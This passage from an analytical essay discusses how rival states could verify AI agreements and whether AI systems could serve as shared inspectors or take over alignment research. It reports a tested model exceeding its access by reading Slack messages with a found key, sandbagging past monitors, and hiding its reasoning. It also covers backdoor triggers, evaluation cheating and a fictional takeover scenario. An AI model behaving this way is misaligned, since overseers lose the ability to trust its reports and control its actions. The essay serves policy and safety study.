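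Training is much harder to prove, because a training run repeats its calculations millions of times. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), quote an earlier estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. They propose proving only a random sample of the steps. Before training, X would publish hashes of its data, starting weights and model structure. It would publish more hashes as training went on, while the inspector's network tap recorded the messages between X's machines. The inspector would then pick a step at random, and X would rerun it on ordinary chips and prove that inputs matching the published hashes produce the recorded messages.

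Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this method would add between 2% and 10% to the cost of training, not counting the cost of producing the proofs. They expect a proof of concept within about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for purpose-built chips. Their main evidence for the cost estimate is a test with eight chips and a 7-billion-parameter model, in which making the calculations exactly repeatable slowed training by 1.6–8.2%. The figures for the largest models are projections. So far the method covers only the initial training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every word. It doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time, or reinforcement learning, which developers increasingly use after initial training.

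A government can combine several methods of checking. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could eventually be enough by itself. Three use hardware to check that declared activities account for everything the data center did: security features in chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three use people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If six independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it about 98% of the time. In practice, some layers could fail together. For instance, a small, loyal team might neither inform on its employer nor reveal anything in interviews.

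The table compares these options.

| Option | What the parties would have to trust | Time needed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network taps with a sealed room | Glass parts, cryptography, their own computers, and the security of the site | Months for a demonstration device, longer for a full system | Training that runs across a whole cluster |
| New functions in chips | The chip's designer and factory | Several years, or six to ten by a less hopeful estimate | Hidden flaws in the chips |
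| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | Cryptography and a tap on the data center's internal network | About 36 months for a proof of concept | Mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | The honesty of informants and staff | Little preparation | Loyal staff who keep quiet |

### Readiness and cost

In a 2025 Oxford report, Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify rules about the computing done in data centers. They thought this could change within a few years if governments made a serious effort, and might not change at all without one. They deliberately based this conclusion on pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centers. They expected detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain much harder to verify.

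Other researchers broadly agree. Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of research before they could be used. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the hardware layers until that research makes substantial progress. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the field is small. Scher and one of Baker's co-authors contributed to the Oxford report, and Scher and Baker both commented on Cankaya's draft.

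The tap design is at an early stage. Cankaya and colleagues tested it in a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, around 2,500 times slower than a single fast data center cable. They don't consider speed a serious obstacle because researchers at Rice University have already built a device that cleans network traffic of hidden messages at full speed. Stock exchanges also use taps routinely. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt exchange, used 60 devices to record and time-stamp its traffic. But none of these systems had to withstand two hostile governments that suspected each other's hardware. The team wants specialists to try to break the design, and says a physical demonstration could use as little as one AI server, one tap and one verification server.

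Such a demonstration would be cheap. The team expects it to take a few engineers a few months, with parts costing less than their labor. Cankaya calculates that 100,000 chips serving customers at full capacity would exchange about 400 gigabits of data per second with the outside world, which a single device costing a few thousand dollars could process. Nobody has published a full breakdown of what passes through an AI data center's cables, though, and the real traffic could be much larger. For a complete system, Cankaya thinks companies and governments will want a cost below 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. These figures are targets rather than estimates.

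If X leads by only a few months, a tool that takes years to develop will arrive too late unless somebody starts well before X needs it. AI labor could plausibly speed up the design work and the search for weaknesses, but it would help less with installing equipment in a rival's buildings. Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras immediately if both governments let them in, but such inspections can't show what the chips are computing. Until the new technology is ready, Y's inspectors could learn that only by seeing code and records that X wants to keep secret, which would require more trust.

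### What the taps would miss

A tap can record traffic only where it is installed, so the design can't find undeclared data centers. Cankaya treats this as a separate problem. Scher and Thiergart think governments should track AI chips from the factory onward instead of searching for hidden buildings, because few companies make advanced chips and inspectors could monitor their supply chain. Governments would also have to account for chips bought before the agreement. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could help, since their information isn't limited to declared sites.

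Training is harder to check than inference. A few hundred chips can serve customers while exchanging little data with anything outside the group, so a tap can easily record that traffic. A large training run may keep a whole cluster in constant communication. Y would then have to either draw the perimeter around the entire cluster, which makes each check much larger, or tap internal connections, which carry far more data.

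Some agreements are easier to check than others. If X and Y agreed to stop training large models, each would only have to show that its declared data centers were doing something else. Checking that all the recorded traffic comes from inference might be enough. Green-lighting is harder to check, because X could train its next model under certain conditions and Y would want evidence that X had met them. The equipment is therefore closest to supporting a simple halt, which Carlsmith thinks governments are less likely to accept than an agreement that includes a way to continue development.

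Taps would reveal least about research on algorithms, because much of it needs few chips. Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties for verification. Such progress also weakens every other check, because the less computing power a dangerous model requires, the more a cheater could do with the 1% that a modest sample can't rule out, or with a small undeclared site.

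Finally, some rules require judgment as well as measurement. Repeating a calculation can prove that X ran a certain model on a certain request, but not whether the model was safe to build or whether an answer about chemistry helped a manufacturer or a weapons maker. In Cankaya's design, software in the sealed room would have to make these judgments, and he expects some of that software to be AI.

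## The case for an AI system as a shared inspector

Green-lighting requires someone to judge X's safety case, and adversaries have trouble finding a neutral evaluator. An AI system might do the job. The two sides could erase it as soon as it had answered their questions, whereas a human inspector would remember what was in a rival's files.

A shared AI inspector is an AI system that examines one government's secrets and reports only agreed conclusions to the other. It could take on questions that no simple program can answer, such as whether safety tests were serious. But both governments would have to trust the AI's motives, and doubt about an AI's motives is the reason a handoff is dangerous.

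### How an inspection would run

Suppose Y wants to know whether X met the agreed conditions before it started training its next model. The two sides would choose an AI auditor together and write down the questions it may answer. X would open its records to the auditor. If a log listed a safety test whose results were missing, the auditor would ask for them. It might also keep a list of possible explanations (X complied, X skipped the test, X edited the results) and revise the odds of each as it read.

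The auditor would write one report, which X and Y would both receive. The report would answer the agreed questions and describe how complete the auditor's access was and whether anyone seemed to be trying to mislead the auditor. The operators would then delete X's records from the auditor's computers.

The statement about access matters because the auditor sees only the data that reach it. X could show it a fake company made of invented messages and edited logs, which generative AI makes easy to produce. An auditor that can explore freely is harder to fool, since the forged records have to agree with one another wherever it looks. Network taps would also help, because X could not replace its training records once Y held hashes of the originals. But much of a safety case consists of documents and discussions that no tap would record in a form that Y could check.

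Rivals would need a far more reliable AI auditor than anyone has demonstrated. Easier uses would probably come first, such as confirming to investors that a company is solvent without showing them its accounts. Researchers could build fake environments and measure how often an AI can tell them from real ones.

The same arrangement could help X and Y negotiate. Each would tell the AI the least it would accept, and the AI would report only whether a deal was possible, so a failed negotiation would reveal little. Either side could still enter a false limit to learn about the other's.

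### A model in place of cryptography

Cryptographers have long known how two millionaires can find out who is richer without revealing their wealth to each other. Their methods turn the question into a circuit of simple logical operations. This works well for comparisons and sums, but nobody can write a question like "Does this safety case hold up?" as such a circuit.

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose letting an AI model act as the trusted third party. The two sides agree on the model, the exact wording of its instructions, what each may submit, and which answers the model may give. In one example, close to the situation of X and Y, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customers' data unsafely, and the business wants to keep its systems secret. The two agree on a model and an instruction, and the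 model reads the code and the database and can answer only YES or NO.

The limit on answers protects X even if the model is treacherous. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so 100 answers carry at most 100 bits. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at 8 bits each, take up 8 trillion bits, so they could not leak this way, but a small, valuable fact easily could. If Y could choose each question after seeing the last answer, 20 questions would be enough to pick out one possibility from a million. The parties therefore have to fix the questions beforehand and make sure that the timing of the answers reveals nothing.

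Shumailov and colleagues require that the model remember nothing between uses, that information move only along fixed paths that the parties can verify, and that the model be both trustworthy and capable of the task. They think these requirements can be only partly met today. To show what full success might look like, they imagine an open model built directly into a chip. The parties would X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, place it in a cage that blocks radio signals, wipe its memory, and let it output only a number from 1 to 10.

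Even this would give weaker guarantees than cryptography, as Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge, because confidence in a model comes from experience of how it behaves rather than from mathematical proof. They think this is partly unavoidable, because a question in ordinary language is often too vague for anyone to prove that an answer is right.

In the paper's own accuracy test, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did badly. It was given 1,000 random networks of 5 to 25 points and asked whether a proposed coloring gave different colors to every pair of linked points. It was right only 35% of the time and recognized just 14% of the correct colorings. That model is now old, and current ones would probably do much better. A more lasting finding is that the models wrote correct code for checking a coloring more often than they checked one correctly themselves. X and Y could therefore have an AI write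 the checking program, read the program line by line, and use its result as the verdict. They would then need little trust in the AI, but the method works only for rules that a program can express.

### Can the inspector keep a secret?

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) built and tested a working version of the idea. Their models run in an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory stays encrypted so that even the computer's owner can't read it.

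An outsider can check what is running in an enclave through remote attestation. A secure chip measures the software as it loads and signs the measurements with a secret key that nobody can extract (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). Duddu and He extend this to the AI itself. Their system hashes the model's weights, then signs a record that ties each answer to that model, its instructions and its inputs. The hashing happens once and takes about a minute, and the signatures add less than 0.2% to the running time.

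So Y could confirm that X had not replaced the inspector with one that favored X. Keeping the inspector from revealing secrets is harder. Duddu and He gave private documents to three small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, and attacked them with questions designed to extract protected details. Without defenses, between 49% and 100% of the questions got the model to repeat protected text. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and added a second AI, from a different maker, to check every answer and rewrite any that leaked protected details. The attacks' success rate fell to between 0% and 4%.

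This is a large improvement, but 4% is still a lot for a rival who can ask many questions. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, 100 attempts would have about a 98% chance of extracting something. At 1% per attempt, the chance would still be 63%. These rates are also a lower limit on the real leakage, because they cover only details that a program had marked as sensitive, such as names, places and dates. X's most valuable secrets are ideas, which such a program would not recognize. X would be much safer with yes-or-no answers to fixed questions.

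Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts the maker of the chip. They pad every answer to a fixed length so that response time reveals nothing, but they assume that other defenses will stop attacks that read secrets from the hardware's physical signals, such as its power use. Both assumptions are weak between hostile states. Ordinary software errors are another danger, even for a company with strong reasons to avoid them. The security firm Trail of Bits examined the enclaves that Meta uses to run AI on WhatsApp messages and found 28 problems, eight of them severe enough that attackers could have bypassed the privacy protections (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). Trail of Bits reported the problems to Meta, but a hostile intelligence service that found one would keep it secret and use it.

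Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that today's enclaves are probably good enough for commercial AI models but not for state secrets, and that it might be foolhardy to assume the United States or China could not break them. The two sides could instead run the inspector in a sealed room, on computers from several supply chains. That would reduce their dependence on any one chip maker, though they would still need to trust the model.

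### What the pilots protected

Two pilots have tested whether organizations can examine an AI model together without showing each other their secrets. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, ran the first in 2024 with staff from the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic. The institute wanted to test a model without revealing the test questions, and Anthropic wanted to keep the model private.

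In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe an evaluation in which each partner kept its material on its own servers and published a fabricated version in the same format. A researcher wrote the evaluation program using the fabricated versions. Both organizations then read the program, checked the enclave and signed the code. The real material traveled to the enclave over an encrypted channel, the evaluation ran, the researcher who had started it received the results, and the enclave shut down. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the material, running the evaluation and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and writing and agreeing to the program took the rest.

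In the 2024 pilot, the "real" material was GPT-2, a public model from 2019, standing in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, standing in for the institute's confidential questions. The institute could also see the structure of the model, which a company would normally hide. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the pilot used public material and did not protect anyone's actual secrets, though Harack describes it as a demonstration on private data and thinks the partners' approach could work at scale today. The pilot did show that two organizations could agree on a program quickly when they wanted to cooperate and nothing was at stake.

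The second pilot, announced in August 2026, used real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that outside evaluators tested a Gemini Flash-Lite model on confidential questions without Google seeing the questions or the evaluators seeing the model's weights. The evaluators were the Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, which used unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI benchmarks. This is much better evidence than the first pilot that the method can protect something valuable. But the enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, so the company being tested also supplied the data center. A rival government probably would not accept that, though these evaluators did.

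Both pilots examined an AI model. They provide no evidence that rivals would accept the judgment of an AI acting as their shared inspector.

### A model that neither side can read

Harack argues that computer code has an advantage over human inspectors because all parties can examine it "down to the byte" and confirm that it does only what they agreed. X and Y can't check an AI model this way. Both can hold a complete copy of its weights, but the weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them how the model will judge a particular safety case. A matching hash proves that the numbers haven't changed, which helps only if the model was trustworthy to begin with.

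The table shows what each side would have to believe about the inspector when it examines X on Y's behalf.

| Belief | What X fears | What Y fears | Best evidence available |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is accurate | A false accusation | A missed violation | Trials on cases with known answers |
| It is neutral | It favors Y | It favors X | Trials that swap the two sides' names |
| It is discreet | It reveals X's methods | It reveals Y's tests to X | Limits on what it can output |
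| It is the same model that both sides tested | Y replaced it | X replaced it | Signed hashes of the weights |

Trials can't rule out a hidden trigger. Someone who helped train the inspector could have taught it to approve any records containing a certain phrase, and it would behave normally in every trial that lacked the phrase. X writes the records the inspector reads, so if X's engineers had planted the trigger, X could set it off whenever it liked. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has already checked the model for known backdoors of this kind, but between rivals that check is one of the hardest parts of the problem.

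X could also cheat without tampering with the model. Both sides need a copy of the inspector to confirm that it is the one they tested. X could try thousands of versions of a misleading safety case on its copy until one passed, then submit that version in the real inspection. Shumailov and colleagues make a similar point about open models, which let attackers develop deceptive inputs in private. Giving both sides a copy makes the inspector easier to verify but also easier to fool. X could lie to a human inspector too, but it couldn't rehearse on a perfect copy of the person.

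When X considers a handoff, it has to judge the motives of an AI that it trained and whose internals it can study, and outsiders may still dispute how well it can determine them. With a shared inspector, X and Y both have to reach the same conclusion about the AI's motives, and each will give little weight to the other's assurances.

### Neutrality between adversaries

Existing models already have political leanings. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Buyl and colleagues asked models from several countries to describe prominent political figures in English and Chinese, then compared how favorable the descriptions were. The same model gave different assessments in the two languages, and Western models disagreed with non-Western ones about figures involved in geopolitical conflicts. These leanings matter more for applying vague standards than for counting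 the chips in a training run. For example, a slight preference could tip a close case about whether X made a "serious effort" to test its model.

X and Y could look for this kind of slant by writing a set of close cases, switching the countries' names in each one, and seeing whether the inspector's verdict changed. Suppose a fair inspector would rule against Y in half of the cases and a slanted one in 60%. About 200 cases would then give the parties an 80% chance of detecting the slant, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. They would also have to vary the language and style of the documents, which can reveal a record's origin even when the names are switched. The test would still miss a deliberate trigger, which has an effect only when someone uses it.

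Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine (2024), an AI mediator, collected the private opinions of small groups of people in the United Kingdom on divisive questions, drafted statements each group might support, and revised them after criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. But they were fellow citizens who could reject any statement without consequence. They didn't have to worry that another participant had trained the mediator, and it handled no secrets. The result suggests that an AI could help negotiators find wording that both sides like, but it provides little evidence about whether a government would accept an AI's finding that the government had broken a treaty.

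### Building the inspector together

X and Y could try to remove suspicion by training the inspector jointly, using data and code that both had approved, at a site where both could watch for tampering. Each would then know that the other had no chance to plant a trigger in secret. They would probably use published methods to avoid giving away their best ones, so the inspector would be weaker than either side's newest systems.

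*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, describes how building a shared AI system could go wrong. In one of its two endings, the United States and China end their arms race by agreeing that their most advanced AI systems will together design a successor to enforce the peace. Both governments accept the new system because both took part in making it. But the AI systems that designed it already had goals of their own, and the successor serves those goals instead of either government's. It eventually kills almost everyone.

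The scenario is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show that this is likely. It does illustrate that building the inspector jointly protects each government from the other, but not from a flaw that both sides' AI systems share. X and Y would face this danger if they used their newest AI systems for the design work, which would also be the fastest approach. They could reduce it by using an older, less capable model, which would probably be worse at hiding bad goals and would have been studied for longer. However, an older inspector would have to detect forgeries made by much newer AI systems.

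### Several inspectors

X and Y could instead use several inspectors from different makers. Suppose three inspectors each have a 10% chance of getting a case wrong, and their errors are independent. If the majority decides, the chance of a wrong verdict falls to 2.8%. If X passes only when all three approve, the chance of missing a violation falls to 0.1%, but a compliant X would fail 27% of the time.

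The inspectors' independence is doubtful, because makers train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods, and a forgery that fools one may well fool the others. Partisanship is a bigger problem. If X's side, Y's side and a third party each supplied one inspector, X's might always approve and Y's might always object. The third party's inspector would then decide every case, and the two governments would again need a single neutral judge. Requiring all three to approve would be no better, since Y's inspector could block X indefinitely.

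Disagreement between inspectors is still useful if it leads to an investigation instead of a verdict. When one inspector objects, the parties could ask it to identify its evidence and have the others examine the same records. They could also run old, well-understood models alongside new ones and examine any case where the old and new models disagree.

### Narrow questions

The most promising way to reduce the need for trust is probably to have the inspector provide evidence instead of a judgment. Suppose Y's own AI searches X's records inside the sealed room and may send out only the identity of a file that appears to break the rules. A few cleared people from both sides, or a simple program, could then check that one file. This check would expose a false accusation, so X doesn't need to believe that Y's AI is accurate or neutral. Y doesn't need a neutral inspector either, because it chose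 and tested the AI itself.

Giving each side its own AI inspector follows the rule that makes network taps attractive, which is that each side should need to trust only its own equipment. It also makes a clean report easier to accept. Nobody can check a finding that X did nothing wrong by looking at a single file, so Y has to rely on the inspector's thoroughness, and would find that easier if the inspector were its own.

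X would still have to keep Y's AI from doing anything else. Naming one file out of a million can convey about 20 bits of information, so X would want a limit on how many files the AI may name and a penalty for baseless accusations. X would also need to be sure that the AI couldn't break out, since it would be a capable system built by a rival and running in a room that holds X's model weights. Y would need protection too, because its model would sit in a building that X controls, along with tests that X must not see in advance. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' secrets even less well than those of the companies they examine.

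The arrangement works well for rules whose violations leave a record that people can recognize, such as a training run above the agreed size or a required test that never took place. It works less well for green-lighting. If Y's AI concludes that X's safety case is too weak, it can't point to a single file that settles the matter, and X's government could reasonably suspect that Y would find any safety case too weak while X was ahead.

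## The case that a handoff needs outsiders' acceptance too

X can begin a handoff without showing anyone its records, which seems to spare it these negotiations. But X still has to satisfy itself that its AI is ready, and Y can react once it learns what X is doing. If Y's reaction can wreck the handoff, X also needs outsiders to accept or at least tolerate it.

### What X has to establish first

Redwood Research proposes, as a rough standard, that when AI systems take over alignment research, the result should be about as acceptable as if a group of fairly virtuous safety researchers were doing the work. To meet this standard, the systems need sound motives, good judgment, and the stability to keep both as they build their successors.

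X has to check its AI's motives first, because good results on its other tests mean little until it has ruled out scheming. It also has to rule out other sources of misleading results, such as an outsider tampering with the training data. X would probably start improving its AI against the tests before it was sure, and if the AI had been scheming, those improvements might not carry over to one that wasn't.

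Judgment is harder to test than ordinary skill. The AI systems would decide when to build a more capable successor and how much safety work to do first, and nobody could quickly tell whether they had decided well. X can only test them on questions that people can check, then argue that the results apply to other questions. Some of the systems' future actions, such as building a smarter AI or lobbying a government, are too risky or expensive to try in a test. Redwood Research expects testing to give developers a useful signal but not high assurance. It thinks the work would probably be "a huge mess" if a developer had only a few months, and much easier with a few years of slower progress or a coordinated pause. Since X leads by only a few months, how well it can test its AI depends partly on whether Y slows down too.

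The scale of a handoff makes stability difficult. Redwood Research imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies, each working at perhaps 50 times human speed for months and doing the equivalent of a decade or two of human work. Over that time the copies could drift from their original goals, mislead one another, or pass flaws to their successors. Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do, so tests of one copy may make a handoff look safer than it is. Redwood Research calls a starting point good enough to avoid these problems the "Basin of Good Deference". It is fairly confident that something like this exists, but not that a developer can easily get there.

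Keeping successors aligned also takes effort away from making them more capable. Suppose X and Y have equal resources, progress is proportional to the effort put into capability, and Y puts all its effort there. If X splits its effort equally between alignment and capability, it progresses at half of Y's speed, and a three-month lead lasts six months. If X has to put ten times as much effort into alignment as into capability, the lead lasts only 3.3 months. Redwood Research thinks this ratio could be anywhere from negligible to about ten, and expects it to fall eventually.

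### What the tests showed by late 2026

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical, the highest level of cybersecurity capability in its risk framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating describes Astra's abilities, not what it would choose to do, but those abilities make it more dangerous to be wrong about its motives.

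OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned than its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the company's own tests and results from two outside groups, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the institute's comparison of Astra with older models. The main results are mixed.

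| Test | Who measured it | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious misbehavior in simulated coding work | OpenAI | 0.063% of tasks | 0.135% |
| False data labels in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 0.17% of runs | 36% |
| Forbidden attack on outside software in a simulated security test | UK AI Security Institute | 29.2% of runs | 6.3% |
| Signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected a test, during the simulated coding work | OpenAI | 9.6% of tasks | 2.8% |
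| Success at controlling its own written reasoning on request | OpenAI | 60.9% | 16.1% |

For the coding test, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff's work, and an AI monitor graded the next step each model produced. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it found a secret key and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI attributes most such behavior to overeagerness and loose readings of instructions. Neither model received a flag for the worst category, actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/n rule, finding no such actions in 54,218 tasks rules out rates above about one in 18,000, if the monitor recognizes every case. At just under that rate, a handoff involving ten million tasks could include about 550 such actions.

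Apollo gave little weight to the false-label result, though it looks like a large improvement. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at a high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had three days for its work and concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

The attacks in the UK institute's test were simulated, and OpenAI's usual safeguards were off. The institute gave Astra difficult security challenges in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive software developers or offered them malicious code. In some runs it reasoned that an action was out of bounds and did it anyway. In one comparison, the behavior fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.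 Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, so it might behave better or worse in a real one. In a separate test closer to the work in a handoff, the institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without prompting.

The last row of the table matters most for a handoff. Models such as Astra write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI found that Astra's chains of thought were often shorter than Sol's and left out evidence that a monitor would need. Astra could also control their content when asked. When one tester told it to think about anything except the question, it described a ceramic mug on a sunlit desk and then answered correctly. When OpenAI instructed it to evade detection, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing.

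OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests that pushed Astra to hide things, and that it found no sign of Astra hiding complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. But testers can only report the kinds of hiding they know how to look for. OpenAI expects that similar declines in future models would soon leave it much less confident in detecting many kinds of misbehavior. X could end up in the same position, with less and less reason to believe its AI's test scores even as they improve from one version to the next.

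### A step backward, and a useful result

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests, OpenAI's next model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and tended to exceed its authority without checking back. OpenAI canceled the release it had planned for October. GPT-6.1 Astra was also better at complex tasks and less likely to give up early. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it remained difficult to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles.

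The episode shows that a developer's tests can catch a problem and stop a release, but also that a new version can be more capable and less aligned than the one before, which a handoff has to avoid at every generation. OpenAI still plans to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Training can apparently repair some of these faults. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports later results from the testing company Gray Swan, which measured how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model tested. These tests cover only one narrow kind of cheating, and a model might recognize them as tests.

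Developers can also miss problems until they start using a model. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways that had not appeared in earlier tests. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and then restored some access. X could do the same in the early stages of a handoff, but not after the AI systems had become too capable to stop.

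In December, OpenAI explained why it combines fixed tests, observation of models in use, and AI agents that search for bad behavior. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* summarizes its reasoning that fixed tests cover only known risks and that more capable models notice signs of an artificial setting and adjust their behavior. More encouragingly, models that reasoned more about how people would grade them heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases. An AI that suspects a test may therefore not be saving its bad behavior for later, though the finding concerns ordinary work and not a chance to take control.

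The strongest evidence for a handoff comes from an Anthropic project described in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The team had Claude work on ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and excessive flattery. For each, Claude read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on another model and measured the results on public benchmarks. The team scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed, and rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

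Anthropic reports that Claude reduced all ten failures, closing 26% to 96% of the gap. On deception it closed 85%, while methods from six experienced human researchers closed 20% on average. The human researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their methods after seeing results, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. Claude's methods also worked on benchmarks it had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

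A second experiment came closer to a handoff, in which AI systems align their more capable successors. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to fix an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, that had not yet received most of its normal alignment training. Sonnet tried over 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap, while the version that Anthropic released closed 72%. Sonnet's best solution used about 2,000 training examples.

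These are the company's own measurements, and they cover only problems that already have a good benchmark. Anthropic notes that it did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training, and that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. A full handoff would consist largely of work that nobody can score this way. The team also checked about 1,600 transcripts for cheating and found attempts in 39, or 2.4%. It thinks it caught most of them because the model's reasoning tended to reveal what it was doing. If Claude's reasoning became as hard to read as Astra's, X could not rely on that check.

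X would therefore have good grounds in late 2026 for letting AI systems do well-defined alignment research with people checking the results, but not for a complete handoff. Outsiders have less evidence, because much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* noted in November.

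### How a rival might respond

Y has reasons to fear both a failed handoff and a successful one. If X's AI systems escape control, they threaten Y as well. If they work as intended, they will do decades of work in months under the control of Y's rival or its government. Redwood Research expects that the AI systems will need to stay ahead of rival projects, and it lists both coordinating with foreign adversaries and sabotaging them as ways to buy time. Better evidence that X's AI is loyal would therefore reduce Y's fear of a failed handoff but increase its fear of a successful one.

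Y might accept what X is doing. Most countries would have little choice, and even great powers have sometimes accepted large losses without a fight. The United States had the only atomic bombs until 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without a major war. But the political scientist Graham Allison studied 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a leading one and counted 12 that ended in war. Scholars dispute some of his cases, and most of those power shifts took decades, whereas a handoff might change the balance within a year.

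Y might instead demand an agreement before X goes further. It would presumably want proof that X's AI was aligned and limits on what X would do with it. Both governments want to avoid an uncontrolled AI, but X's own tests can't yet prove that its AI is safe. Y might accept AI systems that look for new medicines or cheaper energy and object to ones that design weapons or influence its politics, but much research in physics and biology serves both civilian and military purposes. Y would also have to check that X kept its word, which would require the restraint tools that the handoff was supposed to make unnecessary.

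Y's remaining option is coercion, which could mean sanctions, sabotage or military force. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a version of this in 2025 with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, which should deter every state from trying. Rivals could escalate from spying and covert interference with training runs to cyberattacks on chips or power supplies, and finally to strikes on data centers. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the major AI powers are already in this position.

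Hendrycks and his coauthors consider fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems improve AI without people, among the most destabilizing projects. X's handoff of alignment research would be hard to separate from that, since the same AI systems would build and align the next generation. Deterrence doesn't require a signed treaty, but each side needs to know what would provoke an attack, so the paper recommends that states make their warnings clear, build data centers away from cities, and become more transparent to one another.

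The main weakness is that Y may not be able to see a handoff. X would use the same chips and electricity as before, but its researchers would read the results less carefully. Y would need a spy or a whistleblower to learn of it. States have misjudged each other's programs even when the evidence was easier to find. The first Soviet atomic test surprised the US government, which then greatly overestimated Soviet missile numbers in the late 1950s. A rival that can't tell whether a handoff has happened might attack too late, or attack a company that was only doing ordinary research.

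Sabotage may also only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran's enrichment program continued. But a delay could be enough here, because Y needs only a few months to catch up with X. Y would also have reason to act early, before X's AI systems became good at defending their own data centers. That makes deterrence least stable just before a handoff, when X is running the tests meant to make the handoff safe.

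### When Y would rather attack

The earlier example can help show what would make Y tolerate a handoff, though its numbers are only illustrative. If Y does nothing while X rushes ahead, Y faces a 60% chance of extinction and otherwise lives in a world that X leads, which it values at 0.3, so the outcome is worth 0.12 to Y. If Y's sabotage succeeded and both sides then held back, the outcome would be worth 0.63. If failed sabotage led to a war that left Y with nothing, Y would prefer sabotage when it thought the chance of success was above 0.12/0.63, or about 19%.

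The next table shows how this threshold changes if X can convince Y that the handoff carries only a 10% risk of extinction, or that X will share enough of the benefits for Y to value the result at 0.6.

| Y's view of the handoff | X keeps the benefits | X shares the benefits |
|---|---|---|
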